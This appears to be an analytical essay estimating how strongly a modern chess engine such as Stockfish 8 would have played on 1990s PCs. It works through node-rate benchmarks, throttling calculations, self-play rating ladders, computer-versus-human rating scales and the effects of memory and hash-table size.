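hippke had relied on MIPS ratings in 2020 but now thought it better to measure nodes per second directly, because a result from a real PC includes the effects of its memory.

However, the label "Stockfish 8" is probably wrong for the two oldest machines. Their speeds are the same as hammerklavier's, and hammerklavier could get only Stockfish 6 to run on processors that old. The version matters because each does a different amount of work per node. On the 5950X, the hardware site HWCooling (2022) measured 35.4 million nodes a second with Stockfish 13, half the speed in hippke's table. Stockfish had by then added a neural network to evaluate positions, which probably explains much of the difference.

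The measured speed ratio between two processors can depend on the version of Stockfish used. In *AMD 9950x with Stockfish*, a TalkChess thread, Srdja Matovic compared two successive generations of AMD chips. The newer generation was about 1.3 times as fast with Stockfish 14.1 and about twice as fast in another set of benchmarks. Matovic suspected that these benchmarks used a later version, which has a larger network and so gains more from the newer chips' wide arithmetic units.

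Some recorded results are suspect. HWCooling's list shows 9.0 million nodes a second for Intel's i9-12900K and 15.6 million for the much cheaper i5-12400 from the same generation. Something must have gone wrong in the i9 test, but a reader who looked up only that result would have no way of knowing.

The better archives have rules that catch such mistakes. Contributors to rebel13.nl's *Computer Chess Benchmark List* run Stockfish 9 on 42 fixed positions with one processor core. A result counts only if the program examined exactly 81,858,477 nodes, because any other total would mean that it had done different work. The list also records whether the processor could raise its own clock rate during the test. Canbaz's *Stockfish 290815 BenchMarks are NOT Acceptable* is the rules page for a series of lists that has had more than 700 contributors since 2002. It requires one position, a hash table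 of 1,024 MB and a screenshot as proof.

Adam Hair started a similar collection for Stockfish 8, with 30 positions searched to a depth of 24 plies, and other hobbyists soon found gaps in the instructions. They replied in *Stockfish benchmark data* that a 256 MB hash table would fill almost at once on a 12-core machine, and that the time taken to reach a given depth is more informative than the node rate when several cores are working.

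If nobody has recorded a chess result for a machine, a general benchmark is a poor substitute. The website rebel13.nl compared chess speeds with PassMark, a popular processor rating. An Intel i5-4690K from 2014 scored 82% higher on PassMark than an i7-860 from 2009, but was 17% faster at chess. That comparison is a little unfair to the newer chip, because its automatic clock boost was off while the older chip's was on. But an i7-6700HQ from 2015, with the boost on, scored 46% higher than the i7-860 on PassMark and was only 5% faster at chess.

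Game benchmarks can be misleading in a similar way. In *Doom benchmark results*, an archive of PC speeds in the game Doom, a 275 MHz Pentium and a 560 MHz Pentium III both score 155.6 frames a second. The graphics card or its connection to the processor probably set the limit. The archive lists each PC's graphics card, cache, main board and memory settings, which makes such a limit easy to suspect.

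Future researchers will have better chess records for today's machines. In May 2026 SPEC (2026) released a new edition of its processor benchmarks that includes a chess program, a modified Stockfish 15 (SPEC, *706.stockfish_r*). To publish an overall score, testers must run the suite three times and report the medians, or twice and report the slower results. The new edition won't help measure a 486, though, because its chess test uses a 1,600 MB hash table.

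### Throttling a modern machine

The throttling rule follows from counting nodes. Let v_old and v_fast be the speeds, in nodes per second, at which the two computers run the same program. In t_old seconds, the old computer examines

N = v_old × t_old

nodes. The fast computer examines the same number when v_fast × t_fast = N, so

t_fast = t_old × (v_old / v_fast)

The time on the fast machine equals the time on the old machine multiplied by the ratio of the old machine's speed to the fast machine's speed.

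hippke used the rule to give a modern PC the same number of nodes as a 2.4 GHz AMD Athlon 64, a machine on which Stockfish 8 already had a rating. The games behind that rating allowed 15 minutes for 40 moves, or 22.5 seconds a move. hippke put the Athlon's speed at 777,000 nodes a second, so it examined about 17.5 million nodes per move. A PC that runs at 7.8 million nodes a second needs

17.5 million / 7.8 million per second = 2.24 seconds

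for the same search, and the 40 moves take 90 seconds. To imitate slower machines, hippke repeatedly halved the time and had the program play against itself to see how much strength each halving cost.

The same calculation applies to much older PCs. At three minutes a move, a 75 MHz Pentium that runs at 6,200 nodes a second examines 1.1 million nodes, which the modern PC would examine in 0.14 seconds. A 386 at 1,000 nodes a second would examine 180,000, which would take the modern PC 0.023 seconds.

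Any error in the old machine's speed carries over to the throttled time. If a 486 ran at 2,000 nodes a second instead of 1,000, the program should get twice as long. Times this short also cause problems, as MikeB found after adding a throttle setting to Stockfish that halved the thinking time at each step. With three minutes for the game and three extra seconds per move, MikeB saw a difference between steps 17 and 18 but almost none among steps 18, 19 and 20. With 15 minutes and 15 extra seconds per move, steps 18, 19 and 20 did differ. A clock that counts whole milliseconds would explain this, because three minutes halved 17 times is 1.4 milliseconds and halved 18 times is 0.7, while 15 minutes doesn't fall below one millisecond until step 20. Limiting the nodes instead of the time avoids the problem.

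The rule also assumes that a million nodes are worth the same on both machines. This is reasonable if the program uses one core and the same hash table size on each. It is less reasonable with several cores, because they search some positions that a single core would have skipped, so a four-core PC gains less from each million nodes. A multi-core search can also take a different path on each run and even choose a different move, which is why SPEC restricts its version of Stockfish to one core.

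A program throttled to one core and a limited number of nodes still has the modern computer's cache and memory. An old PC may not have had enough memory to hold the same hash table.

### Emulating the old machine

Most PC emulators exist to run old software and do not reproduce the timing of a particular processor. The *Frequently asked questions* for 86Box, an emulator of old PCs, warns that choosing a processor in QEMU, another emulator, changes the name that programs see but not how the emulated processor behaves. Running a chess program on QEMU's "486" therefore cannot establish the speed of a real 486. Bochs runs old software faithfully, but according to Emulation General Wiki it too lacks proper timing. 86Box puts more emphasis on accuracy, but its developers do not plan to emulate the Pentium III or anything newer, because today's computers are too slow.

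Engineers who design processors use simulators that model timing. The best known, gem5, can be quite accurate. In tests that *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) reviews, its predicted running times were off by an average of 7.4% for one ARM processor and 8% for another. *SimNet* (2021) cites errors of 13% for gem5 on a third ARM processor and 9.7% for ZSim, a faster simulator, on an Intel processor.

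But *Performance Debugging through Microarchitectural Sensitivity and Causality Analysis* (2024) found an average error of 87% when gem5 modelled Skylake, a more recent Intel design. An Intel processor breaks each instruction into smaller operations. gem5 used a generic recipe for this instead of Skylake's own, so it got the number of operations wrong by 53% on average. It also left out the cache where Skylake keeps instructions it has already broken down. A simulator's accuracy therefore depends on how well it describes the particular chip. A model of the 486 would have to be checked against a real 486 before anyone could trust it, and anyone who has a real 486 can run the chess program on it directly.

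Detailed simulation is also slow. In *Scaling Architectural Simulation to Giga Instructions Per Second* (2026), gem5 averaged 0.23 MIPS. If a 486 runs at 70 MIPS, gem5 would be about 300 times slower than the original, and one player's 40 moves at three minutes each would take 25 days. The paper's own method averaged 1,010 MIPS, which is faster than a 486, but that figure excludes the time spent recording the program's instructions beforehand. The paper also measured accuracy against gem5, so the method could reproduce gem5's errors.

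### What spoils a comparison

The same obstacles arise outside chess. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared old and new software for optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest way to run a factory. They found they could go back only about 20 years, because the new programs would not run on the old 32-bit computers and the old programs failed to run on one of the newer systems.

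A program that runs on both an old and a new computer rarely suits both. A higher clock rate and faster memory speed up an old program unchanged, but programmers must at least recompile it to use new instructions and redesign it to use several cores. An old program therefore understates what a new computer can do. Similarly, a modern program recompiled for an old processor's smaller instruction set understates what the old computer could do. hippke guessed that running Stockfish 8 on old hardware without adapting it might waste "a factor of a few".

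The move from 32-bit to 64-bit processors has a particularly large effect on chess programs. A chessboard has 64 squares, so Stockfish can store the positions of all the white pawns, for example, in one 64-bit number. A 64-bit processor handles this number in one step, whereas a 486 or Pentium has to treat it as two halves. Programmers in the 1990s could choose methods that suited 32-bit machines better. Koch and colleagues point out that programs already built for 32 bits get no such benefit from a 64-bit processor, and that converting them may even slow them down because larger numbers take up more memory.

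Extra cores and variable clock rates together distort results. A modern processor lowers its clock rate as more of its cores become busy. In rebel13.nl's list, a 16-core AMD chip with a fixed clock rate examined 15 times as many nodes with 16 cores as with one. The four-core i7-860, whose clock rate could vary, examined only 2.7 times as many with four. Dividing a multi-core score by the number of cores may therefore understate the speed of one core working alone. Koch and colleagues could not tell what clock rate their processor had used in any given run, and variations of 25% or more in their timings were not uncommon.

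### A direct hardware test, and a check with chess

To measure the hardware gain by itself, Koch and colleagues ran the same old program, version 7 of the solver CPLEX, on one core each of an 870 MHz Pentium III and an Intel i7-9700. In the first test, CPLEX solved 33 linear programs, which are problems of minimising a linear function under linear constraints. The i7 was 21 times as fast on average, and between 16 and nearly 47 times as fast on individual problems.

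The second test used 16 network problems, in which the solver must send goods through a network as cheaply as possible. The new machine was 20 times as fast on average when it was running nothing else. When a memory-intensive program kept the whole processor busy, the solver ran half as fast, and on one problem the gain fell to about seven times. A recent version of CPLEX was no faster than version 7 on these problems, so two decades of better compilers seem to have made little difference here.

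The i7 was probably running at 4.7 GHz, 5.4 times the clock rate of the Pentium III. The remaining factor of 3.7 must come from doing more work per clock cycle and waiting less for memory.

hippke's table allows a rough check of these results with a very different kind of program. Scaled from 500 to 870 MHz, the Pentium III would run Stockfish at

127,000 × 870 / 500 = 221,000 nodes per second

The AMD 5950X has 16 cores, so each contributes

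71,485,000 / 16 = 4.47 million nodes per second

The ratio is 20.2, almost the same as the averages for the solver. The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Stockfish speeds up in proportion to the Pentium III's clock rate. If slow memory held it back, the true ratio would be higher.
- The 5950X result used all 16 cores. A single core working alone would probably be faster, which would also raise the ratio.
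- Both results come from the same version of Stockfish with similar settings.
- The 5950X is comparable with the i7-9700. In fact it is a newer design, which makes the ratio too high for a comparison with Koch and colleagues' machine.

The last assumption can be tested with a chip much closer to theirs, the Intel i7-6700K in rebel13.nl's list. With its clock fixed at 4 GHz, it ran Stockfish 9 on one core at 2.54 million nodes a second. At 4.7 GHz it would reach about 2.98 million, 13.5 times the Pentium III's speed, though with a slightly different version of the program. So the close match at 20 is partly luck. A gain of 13 to 20 times is a safer estimate for chess on a single core, and its upper part overlaps the range that Koch and colleagues measured.

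## How strong would a modern chess program have been on a 1990s PC?

With three minutes a move on a 75 MHz Pentium, Stockfish 8 would probably have played as well as Kasparov, and perhaps even on a 486. The main evidence is two experiments in which hippke throttled the program on a modern PC and measured how much strength it lost. Stockfish 8 is now an old version. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) announced the first tests of Stockfish 19 by CCRL, a group that rates chess programs by playing them against each other.

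### The 2020 experiment

For *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke had Stockfish 8 play about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against several older programs, which helped calibrate the ratings. hippke varied the number of nodes per game but kept the memory the same, then used old benchmarks of Stockfish and other programs to convert the speeds into MIPS.

At about 100,000 MIPS, the program was rated about 3400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 100 MHz 486. That is a 1,470-fold cut in speed, or ten and a half halvings, so each halving lowered the rating by about 52 points on average.

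hippke thought the computing estimates were off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%. That looks optimistic, since speed readings from real 486s differ by a factor of two. The post also contains a probable slip. It has the rating drop below 3000 at "a few times" 1,000 MIPS, but it describes the cut from 100,000 MIPS as two to three orders of magnitude, which would fit a few hundred MIPS.

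A more serious mistake is the remark that "ELO scales approximately with the square of compute". If that were true, halving the speed would cut a rating of 3400 to 850. hippke's chart has ratings on an ordinary axis and computing on a logarithmic one, and a straight line on such a chart means

rating = a + b × log2(computing)

Each doubling of speed then adds the same b points, about 52 here. This is approximate, because the gain per doubling shrinks as the program gets faster.

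### The 2021 ladder

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke published enough detail for others to repeat the work. Starting from CCRL's rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on the 2.4 GHz Athlon, hippke halved the thinking time twelve times, each time playing the copy with more time against the copy with less. Subtracting the rating loss at each step gives a rating for each thinking time.

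In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had already done a similar experiment with Houdini 3, another strong program, using far more games. The last column of the table shows Houdini's loss at the nearest equivalent halving.

| Thousand nodes per move | Stockfish 8 rating | Points lost in this halving | Houdini 3's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | – | – |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 | 68 |
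| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 | 78 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 | 79 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 | 93 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 | 115 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 | 134 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 | 136 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 | 156 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 | 179 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 | 208 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 | 237 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 | 280 |

Interpolating between the tested node counts gives a rating of 2850, equal to Kasparov's, at about 83,000 nodes per move. Down to that level, each halving of the node count lowers the rating by an average of 59 points, close to the 52 points in the 2020 experiment.

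How strong this makes an old PC depends on how long it may think. The CCRL games allowed 22.5 seconds a move and Kasparov's match about three minutes, which is eight times as long, or three more doublings. Combining the ladder with the recorded speeds of old processors gives these approximate ratings:

| Processor | Nodes per second | Rating at 22.5 seconds a move | Rating at 3 minutes a move |
|---|---|---|---|
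| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1,000 | 2550 | 3000 |
| 486, faster readings | 2,000 | 2750 | 3060 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 6,200 | 2980 | 3210 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 127,000 | 3250 | just over 3300 |

The 2020 result of 2850 for a 486 lies between the two columns. At three minutes a move, searching 83,000 nodes requires only 460 nodes a second, less than half the recorded speed of the 386. hippke's chart still dates Kasparov's level to 1997, but that depends on how it matches node counts to years. The table doesn't account for the smaller hash tables of old PCs, and the speeds of the older machines probably come from Stockfish 6.

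### Why each halving costs more than the last

A program searching only a few thousand nodes a move misses simple tactics that a copy searching twice as many will find. With millions of nodes, both copies find them, and more of their games end in draws. When Laskos matched Houdini at 4,000 nodes a move against Houdini at 2,000, the side with more nodes won 77% of the games and drew 16%. At 16 million nodes against 8 million, 67% of the games were draws. Even if the side with more nodes had won all the rest, it would have scored 66.5%, a lead of only 119 Elo points.

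Programmers have known for decades that searching deeper brings diminishing returns. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports that Ken Thompson's early experiments with his chess machine Belle found a gain of about 200 rating points for each extra ply, but a follow-up found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven.

Chess programmers often quote a gain of 70 points per doubling of speed. For Houdini this is right only around 8 million nodes a move. Laskos offers a better rule of thumb, in which N is the number of nodes per move before the doubling and ln is the natural logarithm:

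gain from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

For N = 1.024 million, ln N is 13.84 and the formula gives 95 points, compared with a measured value of 93. For N = 8.192 million, it gives 71 points, compared with a measured value of 68. Laskos considers the formula reasonable between about a thousand and 100 billion nodes.

The gains shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so the formula implies a highest possible rating. Another forum member summed the gains and got a maximum of about 4540 to 4590. Laskos's more exact curve gave 4870, then 4810 after one more round of games. Estimates that differ by 300 points are a poor forecast of the rating of perfect play, but the curve does flatten. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, thinks today's top programs gain almost nothing from a doubling.

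Over the six lowest halvings of speed in the table, Houdini lost 1,196 points and Stockfish 8 lost a similar 1,127. Over the six highest, Houdini lost 567 and Stockfish only 272.

The old PCs' ratings all depend on those first steps, because they are lower on the ladder. If Stockfish 8 had started from 3302 and lost strength at Houdini's rate, it would have reached Kasparov's level at about 500,000 nodes a move, six times the ladder's figure. At three minutes a move, that requires 2,750 nodes a second, which is faster than the 486s ran it but less than half the 75 MHz Pentium's speed. The Pentium's rating would drop from 3210 to about 2990.

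Stockfish may lose less strength from a halving of speed when it is already running fast. But hippke's published command doesn't load a set of opening positions, so the games apparently all began from the normal starting position. Two copies of a strong program could then play many similar drawn games, which would make the loss of strength at high speeds look too small.

### How much of the ladder is noise

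hippke played 100 games at each step in the upper half of the ladder and 1,000 in the lower half. The number of games determines how precisely a match measures a rating difference. Near an even score, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. If two thirds of the games are draws, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The standard error of the average over 100 games is a tenth of that, 2.9 percentage points, or 20 rating points. This gives a 95% margin of about 40 points either way.

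| Match | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 games, nearly even, two thirds drawn | ±40 points |
| 1,000 games, nearly even, two thirds drawn | ±13 points |
| 1,000 games, one side about 300 points stronger | ±25 points |

The true loss in the first halving, measured at 14 points, could therefore be zero or 50. But chance can't explain the whole difference from Houdini. Stockfish lost 97 points over the first four halvings and Houdini lost 318, and the margin of error on Stockfish's total is only about 80.

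Errors in separate matches partly cancel, so their squares add up, not the errors themselves. With a standard error of 20 points for each of the first six steps and 10 for each of the last six, the standard error at the bottom of the ladder is

√(6 × 20² + 6 × 10²) = 55 points

and the 95% margin is about 110. Near Kasparov's level it is about 100, so sampling error alone allows any figure between 45,000 and 123,000 nodes a move.

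Successive halvings in the lower half of the ladder lowered the rating by 175, 86 and 277 points, which is more variation around a smooth curve than matches of 1,000 games should produce. Clock rounding, which probably distorted MikeB's shortest tests, may also have affected these results, because twelve halvings of 90 seconds leave only about half a millisecond a move. Laskos limited the nodes instead of the time, and Houdini's rating losses grow steadily all the way down.

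Adding up the steps also assumes that the gain from two doublings equals the sum of their separate gains. In the Houdini discussion, Uri Blass suspected that a direct match at four times the nodes would show a smaller lead than this sum. Laskos expected a slightly larger one, at least where the differences were big, but neither of them played such a match.

### Self-play exaggerates differences

In the ladder matches, Stockfish played only itself, and self-play tends to exaggerate differences in strength. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) reports that version 13 was 631 points stronger than version 3 in the Stockfish team's own tests. On the CCRL list, where both versions face many other programs, the difference was 379 points, or 60% as much.

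A likely reason is that two versions of a program share most of their knowledge and weaknesses. The stronger one finds nearly everything the weaker one finds and a little more, so its advantage decides a large share of the games. An unrelated program has different strengths and weaknesses, which make the results less one-sided.

Self-play therefore overstates the rating loss from each halving of speed, and the ladder rates slow machines too low. Kasparov's level is 452 points below the top of the ladder. If the 60% ratio applied here too, a real loss of 452 points would appear as 753 points on the ladder, and the program would match Kasparov at about 22,000 nodes a move instead of 83,000. However, the ratio comes from different versions of Stockfish and may not hold for one version at different speeds. Self-play should distort the 2020 experiment less because that experiment included games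 against older programs.

Forecasts based on self-play have been too high before. Regan quotes a 1990 paper by Hans Berliner and colleagues, who warned that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gain. In the same year, Hsu's team projected that a much faster successor to their machine Deep Thought would reach a rating of 3400. That successor, Deep Blue, was far below that level in 1997.

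### Slow Stockfish against other programs

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole ladder by late 2026, but hobbyists have tested very slow versions of Stockfish against other opponents. In Vinvin's 2016 thread, MikeB gave a development version of Stockfish 1/2,400 of its normal thinking time to imitate a 33 MHz 486. It scored 27.5 out of 40 against Zappa 1.1, which CCRL rated at 2604. That result gave the slowed Stockfish a rating of 2722, plus or minus 90.

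With one minute for the game and one second extra per move, this should have left Stockfish about 2,000 nodes a move. At that node count, its rating on hippke's ladder would be below 1900. The gap is too large for self-play to explain. The throttle probably didn't work as intended, because the allowance was only about a millisecond a move. In sample games with an even harsher setting, Stockfish still searched seven to ten plies, which is suspiciously deep for a few hundred nodes.

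Two tests with Stockfish 13 are more useful. In *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, Petersen (2021) ran it on an emulated Macintosh and limited it to about 300 nodes a second. It had 45 seconds a move, enough to search about 13,000 nodes, and could also search during its opponent's turn. It won 52 games, lost 3 and drew 4 against an emulated Mephisto Genius, a chess computer with an accepted rating of 2233. Petersen's rating software rated Stockfish 13 at 2608, about 250 points above Stockfish 8's rating on the ladder for the same number of nodes.

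hippke found that Stockfish 13 with 20,000 nodes a move was about as strong as Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, with 16 million. In a separate match of 1,911 games, hippke estimated Rebel's rating on modern hardware at 2689. That is probably somewhat high, because the time settings gave Stockfish about 3 million nodes a move, not the 17.5 million behind the rating hippke used for it. Taken at face value, it puts Stockfish 13 about 190 points above Stockfish 8's rating on the ladder for 20,000 nodes.

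At full speed, Stockfish 13 is about 330 points stronger than Stockfish 8, according to hippke's figures. A lead of 190 to 250 points at low speed is therefore unsurprising, and neither test suggests that this part of the ladder is far too low.

Stockfish plays much worse when it searches very few nodes. In October 2020, a member of hammerklavier's thread claimed that a Stockfish with a neural network could play at 2400 while searching a single ply. Another member, mwyoung, tested it against Mephisto Gideon, a 1993 program running on a modern PC. Stockfish averaged about 4,000 nodes a move and lost all eight games. Stockfish 8 is rated about 1900 on the ladder at that speed, so a heavy defeat would be expected.

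### Computer ratings are not human ratings

Kasparov earned his 2850 rating against people, while Stockfish's 3302 comes from games against other programs, and very few games have been played between the two groups. According to Regan, notable matches between people and computers under standard tournament conditions totaled at most a few hundred games over about 40 years.

Even rating lists from the same testers can use different scales. Banks reports a rating for Stockfish 18 of 4093 on CCRL's list for one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 3829 on its list for another. The testers strongly advise readers to compare several lists.

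The Swedish Chess Computer Association tried to match its list to human ratings by using tournament games against Swedish players, according to its statement in ChessBase's *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*. It had used such games since 1984, and sometimes discarded older ones because people had learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. From 1991 the level of the list depended on 337 games from 1987 to 1991, and the association regretted that it had been unable to play more.

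A sample of 337 games can estimate the general level of the ratings to within about 30 points, if the players who took part were typical. It can't show whether the scale still holds for programs hundreds of points stronger than those of 1991. The testers' corrections suggest that computer ratings tend to be too high. Chess Programming Wiki lists seven adjustments between 1985 and 2000, all downward, totaling about 280 points. The largest, 100 points in 2000, was made because the top programs' ratings looked too high compared with human ratings.

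If CCRL's ratings are also too high, Stockfish needs a rating above 2850 on that list to match Kasparov. It would need 123,000 nodes a move instead of 83,000 if the ratings are 100 points too high, and 336,000 if they are 200 points too high. Searching 336,000 nodes in three minutes takes about 1,900 nodes a second, close to the fastest speeds measured on a 486. This error works in the opposite direction to the error from self-play, and no one knows which is larger.

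The 75 MHz Pentium has more room for error. Its rating is about 360 points above Kasparov's on hippke's ladder, and about 140 points above using Houdini's losses instead. It would fall below his level only if Houdini's losses applied and CCRL's ratings were also much too high.

Regan avoids the problem of separate rating pools by judging the moves directly. The method uses the program Rybka 3 to analyse a player's moves, then compares their quality with that of moves from thousands of games by people of known strength. For the 1997 match, it rates Deep Blue at 2850, plus or minus 190, and Kasparov at only 2585, plus or minus 260. The margins are wide because each side made only about 200 moves, and the method partly measures how closely a player resembles Rybka. Still, the result suggests that Kasparov played below his usual strength, so a player rated below 2850 might have won the match.

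### The Swedish list as a comparison

hippke compared the throttled Stockfish with the top program on the Swedish list in each year. That list suits the purpose because its games use a pace similar to Kasparov's match. According to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019), each side has two hours for its first 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move.

The curve begins in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, a chess computer with a 4 MHz processor and a rating of 1631. *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020), which covers 153,481 games, puts Stockfish 11 first at 3558, with a margin of about 45 points. The average gain was 54 points a year, and AI Impacts treats the trend up to 2018 as roughly linear.

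The Swedish curve reflects improvements in both programs and computers, while Stockfish 8's reflects only faster computers. The gap between them on similar hardware therefore shows how far ahead the later software was. In December 1996, for example, the Swedish list rated Rebel 6 at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a slightly slower Pentium, Stockfish 8 would have rated about 3210 on hippke's ladder, or 2990 with Houdini's losses. Stockfish's lead is roughly 600 to 800 points, and applying the 100-point cut of 2000 to Rebel's earlier rating would widen it. The comparison mixes two lists, but their scales would have to differ by hundreds of points to erase the lead.

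The Swedish curve is less reliable for dating when ordinary programs reached Kasparov's level. According to hippke, Shredder 9 passed human players in 2005, running on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. The association didn't start moving programs to a faster machine until 2008, so its top programs in 2005 and 2006 ran on a type of processor that first went on sale in 2000. On an up-to-date PC, they would probably have reached Kasparov's level somewhat earlier than the curve shows.

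## How much do memory size and memory speed matter?

hippke's throttled Stockfish searched as few positions as a 486 would have, but it kept the memory of a modern PC. By hippke's account, the hash table in the 2020 experiment took up 1 GB. In hammerklavier's thread, Vinvin put the entire memory of a typical 486 at 4 to 8 MB.

A program can't run at all if memory is too small to hold it and its essential data. If they fit, but the memory is slow or leaves little room for extras such as a hash table, the program runs but gets less done. This second effect, unlike the first, is a matter of degree and can be expressed as a loss of speed.

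### How a processor waits for memory

When a processor needs data, it checks its cache first. If the data is there, it arrives within a few cycles. If not, there is a cache miss, and the processor tries the next, larger cache, if there is one, and then main memory. It fetches a whole block, 16 bytes on a 486 and 64 on a recent Intel chip, because programs often use neighbouring data next. The new block replaces an older one in the cache.

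Latency is the time one memory request takes. It matters most when a program jumps around in memory, for example to look up positions in a hash table. Bandwidth is the amount of data memory delivers per second, and it matters most when a program works through long lists of numbers in order.

The average wait depends on how often the processor misses:

average access time = time for a hit + (share of requests that miss × extra time for a miss)

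Suppose a cache hit takes one cycle and 5% of requests miss. If a miss adds 15 cycles, the average request takes 1 + 0.05 × 15 = 1.75 cycles. If a miss adds 100 cycles, the average rises to 6, and the miss rate would have to fall to 0.75% to bring it back to 1.75. Newer processors need much larger caches because each miss takes more cycles.

The penalties of 15 and 100 cycles come from a comparison that a reader posted under hippke's 2020 article. It sets a 100 MHz 486 against the Intel i9-9900K, an eight-core desktop processor from 2018:

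| | 486 at 100 MHz | i9-9900K | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one core | 70 MIPS | 50,000 MIPS | about 700 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 130 MB a second | 40 GB a second | about 300 times |
| Memory latency | 150 nanoseconds | 21 nanoseconds | about 7 times |
| The same latency in cycles | 15 | 100 | none: nearly 7 times worse |

A memory request on the 486 takes five cycles of a 33 MHz memory connection, or about 150 nanoseconds, and 100 cycles at 4.7 GHz take about 21 nanoseconds. Both latencies look like best cases, so the sevenfold improvement is only approximate.

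The gap in bandwidth is wider than it appears in the table, because all eight cores of the i9-9900K share the same memory. The 486 could fetch almost 2 bytes per instruction, while the i9-9900K can fetch about a tenth of a byte per instruction when all its cores are busy.

Processor speed grew faster than memory speed because smaller transistors let processor designers raise the clock rate and do more work in each cycle, while makers of memory chips used them mainly to store more data on each chip. A request to memory also has to travel across the circuit board and back, and smaller transistors do little to shorten that trip.

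### The objection to the 2020 experiment

The reader argued that hippke had rated Stockfish too low on old hardware. If memory improved less than MIPS, a 486 spent less of its time waiting for memory than a modern PC does, so comparing them by MIPS makes the 486 look slower than it was.

hippke replied with benchmark results for Stockfish 9. An AMD Ryzen 1800, rated at 304,510 MIPS, ran it at 14,377,000 nodes a second, and a 150 MHz Pentium, rated at 282 MIPS, ran it at 5,626. hippke put this at 19.9 nodes per MIPS for the Ryzen and 47.2 for the Pentium, but the two results are the wrong way round:

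Ryzen: 14,377,000 / 304,510 = 47.2

Pentium: 5,626 / 282 = 19.9

So the old chip's chess performance per MIPS was less than half the new one's, the opposite of what the reader expected. The slip doesn't affect hippke's conclusion that the effect reduces the hardware overhang slightly, by a factor of about two, which hippke equated with 18 months of progress.

The reader's argument probably fails because it accounts for how long a cache miss takes but not how often one happens. *History of Memory Wall in Computer Chess?* (Matovic, 2020), a TalkChess discussion, starts from the premise that today's chess programs fit entirely in the processor's cache, including their lookup tables, and use main memory only for the hash table. The 486s that hammerklavier tested had 256 KB of external cache on the main board. Stockfish was written for processors with megabytes of cache, so on a 486 it probably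 had to fetch its own code and tables from main memory repeatedly.

In Vinvin's thread, hammerklavier reported 6,000 nodes a second on a 133 MHz Pentium II with its cache switched off. Scaling the recorded speed of a 500 MHz Pentium III, a closely related chip, down to 133 MHz gives about 34,000 with the cache on. Switching off the cache therefore made the chip roughly five or six times slower.

Waiting for hash table lookups hardly slows an old PC. A 33 MHz 486 that examines 1,000 positions a second uses 33,000 cycles on each, so a 15-cycle wait is trivial. The 4 GHz i7-6700K in rebel13.nl's list uses about 1,600 cycles per position, so a 100-cycle wait takes up 6% of them.

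Slow memory can't explain the whole factor of 2.4 between the Pentium and the Ryzen, because the Pentium also has to handle each 64-bit number in two halves. The Pentium's measured node rate is also questionable, because it is lower than the 6,200 nodes a second that hammerklavier got from a Pentium with half the clock rate, though with an older version of Stockfish. The memory penalty is about as large as the uncertainty in the measurements. The penalty applies only to estimates that start from MIPS, since a node rate measured on a real 486 already includes it.

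### The size of the hash table

The size of the hash table hippke used in 2020 is uncertain. hippke described 1 GB as Stockfish 8's default, but in 2021 gave the default as 128 MB. The Stockfish project's FAQ now lists it as 16 MB. It was 32 MB until August 2014, when a developer cut the program's minimum memory by 16 MB, according to the change log in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20140805-0342*. Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, so its default was probably 16 MB. If hippke didn't change the setting, the table was only two to four times the size of a typical 486's whole memory, and most of the objection no longer applies.

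Once the hash table is large, its exact size matters little. hippke put its effect on Stockfish at "only a few ELO". In *Hash experiment*, fastgm found that giving the program Komodo Dragon 2,048 MB instead of 128 MB made almost no difference in games of two minutes plus one second a move. But this may not hold for the few megabytes that a 486 could spare.

The Stockfish developers have measured what happens with very small tables. *Useful data*, a page of their wiki, reports tests of Stockfish 15.1 in short games, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move for each side, and in games four times as long:

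| Hash table | Elo lost in short games | Elo lost in long games |
|---|---|---|
| 256 MB | not tested | baseline |
| 128 MB | not tested | 1 |
| 64 MB | baseline | 1 |
| 32 MB | 4 | 12 |
| 16 MB | none | 21 |
| 8 MB | 11 | 32 |
| 4 MB | 22 | 52 |
| 2 MB | 30 | 67 |
| 1 MB | 48 | 95 |

The error margins are about 9 to 13 points for the short games and 4 to 8 for the long ones. So at a modern PC's speed, the "a few Elo" figure for 128 MB does not hold for 4 MB, where the loss in long games is about 50 points.

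An old PC fills its table far more slowly, though, and the loss from a small table depends on how many positions are searched per megabyte. In the long games Stockfish searched four times as many positions as in the short ones, and it needed four times as much memory to keep the loss about the same. It lost 22 points with 4 MB in short games and 21 with 16 MB in long ones. With 1 MB in short games it lost 48 points, and with 4 MB in long ones it lost 52.

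This makes it possible to apply the results to old PCs. The wiki assumes a speed of about a million nodes a second. In a short game of 60 moves, each side has 96 seconds, so it searches about 1.6 million nodes a move. With an 8 MB table that is 200,000 nodes per megabyte, and with 4 MB it is 400,000. At three minutes a move, with table sizes that would have been plausible at the time, the old PCs compare as follows:

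| Processor | Nodes per move | Assumed hash table | Nodes per megabyte | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 180,000 | 1 MB | 180,000 | 10 points |
| 486, faster readings | 360,000 | 2 MB | 180,000 | 10 points |
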